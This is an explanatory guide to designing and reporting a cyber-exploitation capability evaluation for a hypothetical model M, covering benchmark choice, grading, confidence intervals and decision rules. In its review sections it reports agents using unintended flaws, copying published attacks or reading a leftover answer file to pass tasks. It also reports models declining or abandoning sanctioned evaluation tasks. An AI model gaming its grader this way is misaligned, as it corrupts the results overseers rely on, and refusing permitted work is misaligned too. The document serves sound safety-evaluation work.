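### Which benchmark to build on

Several public benchmarks use real software flaws, but they don't all test the same ability.

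| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Attack web applications |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Trigger a known flaw |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Find a flaw and write a fix for it |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Turn a known flaw into a working attack |

In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an agent passes the first stage by making a program crash, and the later stages test the agent's fix. A crash alone doesn't give an attacker control of a machine, so even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't settle the claim about M.

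CVE-Bench tests the right ability, but its success criterion has changed. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 repaired faults that an audit had found, and version 2.1.0 stopped counting an arbitrary file upload as a success and required the agent to run its own code on the server. A designer who reuses the benchmark therefore needs to name the version. Published scores also come from tests in which agents knew different amounts about the flaw, and one developer reported results on 34 of the 40 tasks.

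The closest match is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which uses flaws from ordinary programs, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the Linux kernel. The agent gets a description of the flaw, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It then has two hours to gain enough control of the target to read a random code. The best agent, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks.

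The developer keeps this format but makes three changes. The first is to test M with the target's standard protections switched on, because real servers usually have them. Wang and colleagues ran their main test with these protections off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks that agents had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21.

The developer also changes the information M receives. By default, ExploitGym supplies the triggering input and withholds the fix. Someone attacking a newly published flaw in open-source software can usually see the fix but may not have a triggering input. The developer therefore gives M the announcement and the fix. This change is easy because ExploitGym lets designers include or withhold each piece of information separately.

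Finally, the developer uses only flaws published after M's training data ends, so that M can't have memorized them in training. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes an automated way to rebuild newly published flaws as test environments, and compares how models do on flaws from before and after the models' release.

The developer draws 60 flaws at random from all those that meet these conditions, taking at most one from each software project to keep them as independent as possible. Some of the 60 may be impossible to attack in practice. The developer keeps these and counts them as failures, because a real attacker would waste time on them too. To test a claim that M *cannot* build attacks, the developer would do better to use only flaws that specialists have already attacked successfully.

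### From 96 passes to an estimate of 31%

M gets five separate runs on each flaw, or 300 in total. A run can last up to six hours, so five in a row would take at most 30 hours. The budget therefore constrains M more than the three-day limit does.

A program grades each run by checking whether M submitted the random code, and reviewers then read every run that passes. The program passes 96 runs (32%), and the reviewers void 12 of them. In seven, M attacked the machine through a different flaw, in three it copied a published attack, and in two it found the code in a file the testers had left behind. That leaves 84 successes, or 28%.

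Models in ExploitGym often exploit a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured the code on 210 tasks, but on 90 of them it hadn't used the intended flaw. Finding and exploiting a different flaw is arguably more worrying than using the published one, so the developer separately reports the seven runs in its own test where this happened. They don't count as successes here because the claim is about published flaws.

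Wang and colleagues used AI agents to sort these cases. They compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts every time, and the other wrongly accepted two runs that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the second judge graded Mythos Preview's runs, so a few of that model's 157 successes may be false. M's developer has only 96 passes to check, so human reviewers can read all of them.

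The program may also have failed some runs that should have passed. The reviewers draw 40 of the 204 failures at random and find two in which M's attack worked but the target machine restarted before M could submit the code. That is 5% of the sample, and 5% of 204 is about 10, so the estimated number of successes rises to about 94.

| Stage | Successes in 300 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 96 | 32% |
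| After review of all passes | 84 | 28% |
| After allowing for missed successes | about 94 | 31% |

The last step is much less certain than the review. With a sample of 40, the number of missed successes could plausibly be from 2 to a little over 30, which would put the rate between 29% and 39%. The developer should report 28% as the confirmed result and 31% next to it as an estimate.

### How uncertain is the 28%?

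If the 300 runs are independent, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 300), or about 0.026. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 23 to 33%.

But the runs aren't independent, as the results for each flaw show.

| Successes in five runs | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 |

M beat six of the 60 flaws in all five runs. If every run had the same 28% chance of success, M probably would not have done this for even one flaw. This suggests that some flaws are easy for M and others are hard or impossible, so a second run on the same flaw provides less new information than a run on a new flaw.

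To allow for this, the developer calculates a success rate for each flaw and treats the 60 rates as the sample. Their standard deviation is 0.35, so the standard error is 0.35/√60, or about 0.045. The margin grows to 9 points and the interval to about 19 to 37%. This kind of grouping is called clustering, and here it means that 300 runs give about as much precision as 99 independent ones.

The right interval depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a NIST framework, AI 800-3, that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy here is M's success rate on these 60 flaws, and its only uncertainty comes from M's inconsistency between runs on the same flaw. Generalized accuracy is M's success rate on the wider class of flaws. Its uncertainty also includes which flaws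 were sampled, since another 60 might have been easier or harder.

| Question | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| How often does M succeed on these 60 flaws? | 24 to 32% |
| How often would M succeed on flaws like these? | 19 to 37% |

The interval from the first calculation, 23 to 33%, is slightly too wide for the 60 flaws and much too narrow for newly published flaws in general. The claim is about newly published flaws in general, so the developer needs 19 to 37%. Adding the missed successes and the uncertainty from the small audit gives roughly 22 to 41% around the estimate of 31%.

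The same distinction matters when comparing models. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of questions. M might clearly beat last year's model on these 60 flaws, but the developer still couldn't be confident that M would beat the older model on the next 60.

NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, for run *j* on flaw *i*:

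log-odds of success in run *j* = μ + *b*ᵢ

Here μ reflects M's general ability, and *b*ᵢ is how much easier or harder flaw *i* is than average. The model assumes that the values of *b*ᵢ follow a bell curve. When Keller and colleagues tried such models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, they often got narrower intervals than simple averages gave. They also got an estimate of each question's difficulty, which can help to find faulty questions. M never beat 28 of the 60 flaws, though, and if many of those are impossible to attack, a bell curve may fit the values of *b*ᵢ badly. For this test the simple average seems safer as the main result, with the mixed model as a check.

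### More flaws or more runs?

A margin of *m* requires about (1.96 × *s*/*m*)² flaws, where *s* is the standard deviation between flaws. With *s* = 0.35, a margin of 9 points requires 58 flaws, so the developer chose 60. A margin of 5 points would require 188.

Extra runs on the same flaws help much less. The following table shows the estimated margin for other designs, based on the variation in M's results.

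| Flaws | Runs per flaw | Total runs | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 11.4 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 8.3 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5.1 |

Spreading the same 300 runs over 300 flaws instead of 60 would give a much smaller margin, but setting up a flaw costs far more than doing a run. If engineers spend $2,000 rebuilding each flaw and each run costs $60, the design costs $138,000 with 60 flaws and $618,000 with 300.

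Repeated runs also show how much an attacker gains by trying again. M beat 32 of the 60 flaws (53%) at least once in five runs. An estimate based only on the 28% average, assuming independent runs, would have been 81%.

### What if M had never succeeded?

If M succeeds on none of 60 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 5%. With a chance *p* of success on each trial, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. When there are no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The same approximation applies to graders' errors, so the ExploitGym judge that made no mistakes on 58 runs could still have an error rate of about 5%.

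To bring the upper limit on M's success rate for the wider class down to 1%, the developer would need about 300 flaws. Five failures on each of 60 flaws also make 300 runs, but dividing 3 by 300 to get a 1% limit would be valid only if the runs were independent. Suppose M can always attack 4% of flaws and never the rest. A random sample of 60 has a 9% chance of containing none of the flaws M can attack, and M would then fail every run, no matter how many runs the developer gave it.

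### What to fix in advance

Suppose the developer had set its threshold at 30% and ignored the margins. The automatic result (32%) would be above it, the reviewed result (28%) below it, and the corrected estimate (31%) above it. Anyone who knew these numbers could pick whichever result gave the answer they wanted. Before the first run, the developer therefore has to write down the threshold and which of the three results it will compare with it.

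The developer registers a decision rule with an outside body. The rule uses the rate after review and the interval for the wider class. If the whole interval is above 10%, the developer will treat the capability as present and restrict access. If the whole interval is below 10% and M had a strong setup, the developer will treat the capability as absent. If the interval includes 10%, the developer will restrict access for now and test more flaws. The lower end of M's interval is 19%, so the capability counts as present, and neither the 12 voided runs nor the audit could have changed that.

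The design also needs rules for excluding runs. If the target machine doesn't start or the service that runs M goes down, the testers repeat the run. If M attacks through a different flaw, the run counts as a failure for this claim. Dropping these 12 voided runs from the total instead would raise the rate from 28.0% to 29.2%. The testers can drop a whole flaw only if they find its environment broken for a reason unrelated to M's results. Refusals also need a rule, because a model can still refuse after a product's filters are switched off. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks under a programme that had disabled the filters.

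Under the stopping rule, the test ends after 300 valid runs. If the developer instead checked the results after every 60 runs, using a conventional test at the 5% level, and stopped as soon as they looked significant, the five checks would raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

### What to pilot

Before registering the final plan, the developer tests the full procedure on eight flaws that won't count toward the result. A specialist's attack should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. The reviewers also read the same few runs and compare their verdicts.

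The pilot can also show whether M stops too early. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often decided that a flaw couldn't lead to an attack and stopped, after 14 minutes on average compared with 67 for the older model. If M does this, a prompt that tells it to keep looking may raise its score considerably. The time limit needs a check as well. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after two, with no clear plateau, so M's six hours may be too few to show its best performance.

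Eight flaws give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its largest reasonable value is about 0.5, which would occur if M always beat half the flaws and never beat the others. A margin of 9 points would then require 119 flaws. A developer who can't test that many can use 60 and accept that the margin may be wider.

### What to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, but expect it to be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. A report on the test of M might contain the following.

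| Group | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The kind of criminal it has in mind, the 10% threshold and when it set it, and one example task with sensitive details removed |
| Construction and grading | How it drew the 60 flaws, how the program and the reviewers graded, how often reviewers agreed, and why they voided 12 runs |
| Elicitation | The exact version of M, which safeguards were off, the agent program, and the limits of six hours and $200 |
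| Performance | 28%, the interval of 19 to 37%, five runs per flaw, and results under other conditions, such as with the target's defences off |
| Baseline | Why it had no human comparison group, and how last year's model did on the same flaws |
| Interpretation | Its conclusion, what result would have reversed it, where it registered that rule, and any disagreement among its staff |

The interpretation group also includes two items that developers could easily forget: a forecast of how much performance might improve over the next few months, and how long the safety team had to study the results before release. A team may miss things in two days that it would find in two weeks.

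All of this has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in someone else's paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's confirmation. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could describe a badly designed test completely and get full marks, but readers could at least see its flaws.

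### The sentence that the result supports

The developer can write, "Running alone with its safeguards off, M turned newly published serious flaws in open-source server software into working attacks on test machines in 28% of runs. Each run was limited to six hours and $200. For flaws of this kind, the rate is probably between 19% and 37%." If the 300 runs cost $18,000 in total, the developer can add that each success cost about $214.

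The 28% is a share of runs against test machines, so it wouldn't support a news report that "M can break into 28% of organisations that are slow to install fixes." Some organisations don't use the affected software, others keep it off the internet, and some have staff who would notice the attack. The test didn't measure how common each of these situations is.

M failed 72% of its runs, which doesn't mean that "M fails on 72% of new flaws," as the developer's marketing team might prefer to say. M failed all five runs on 28 of the 60 flaws, or 47%, and it might have succeeded on some of those with more time, more attempts or a better agent program.
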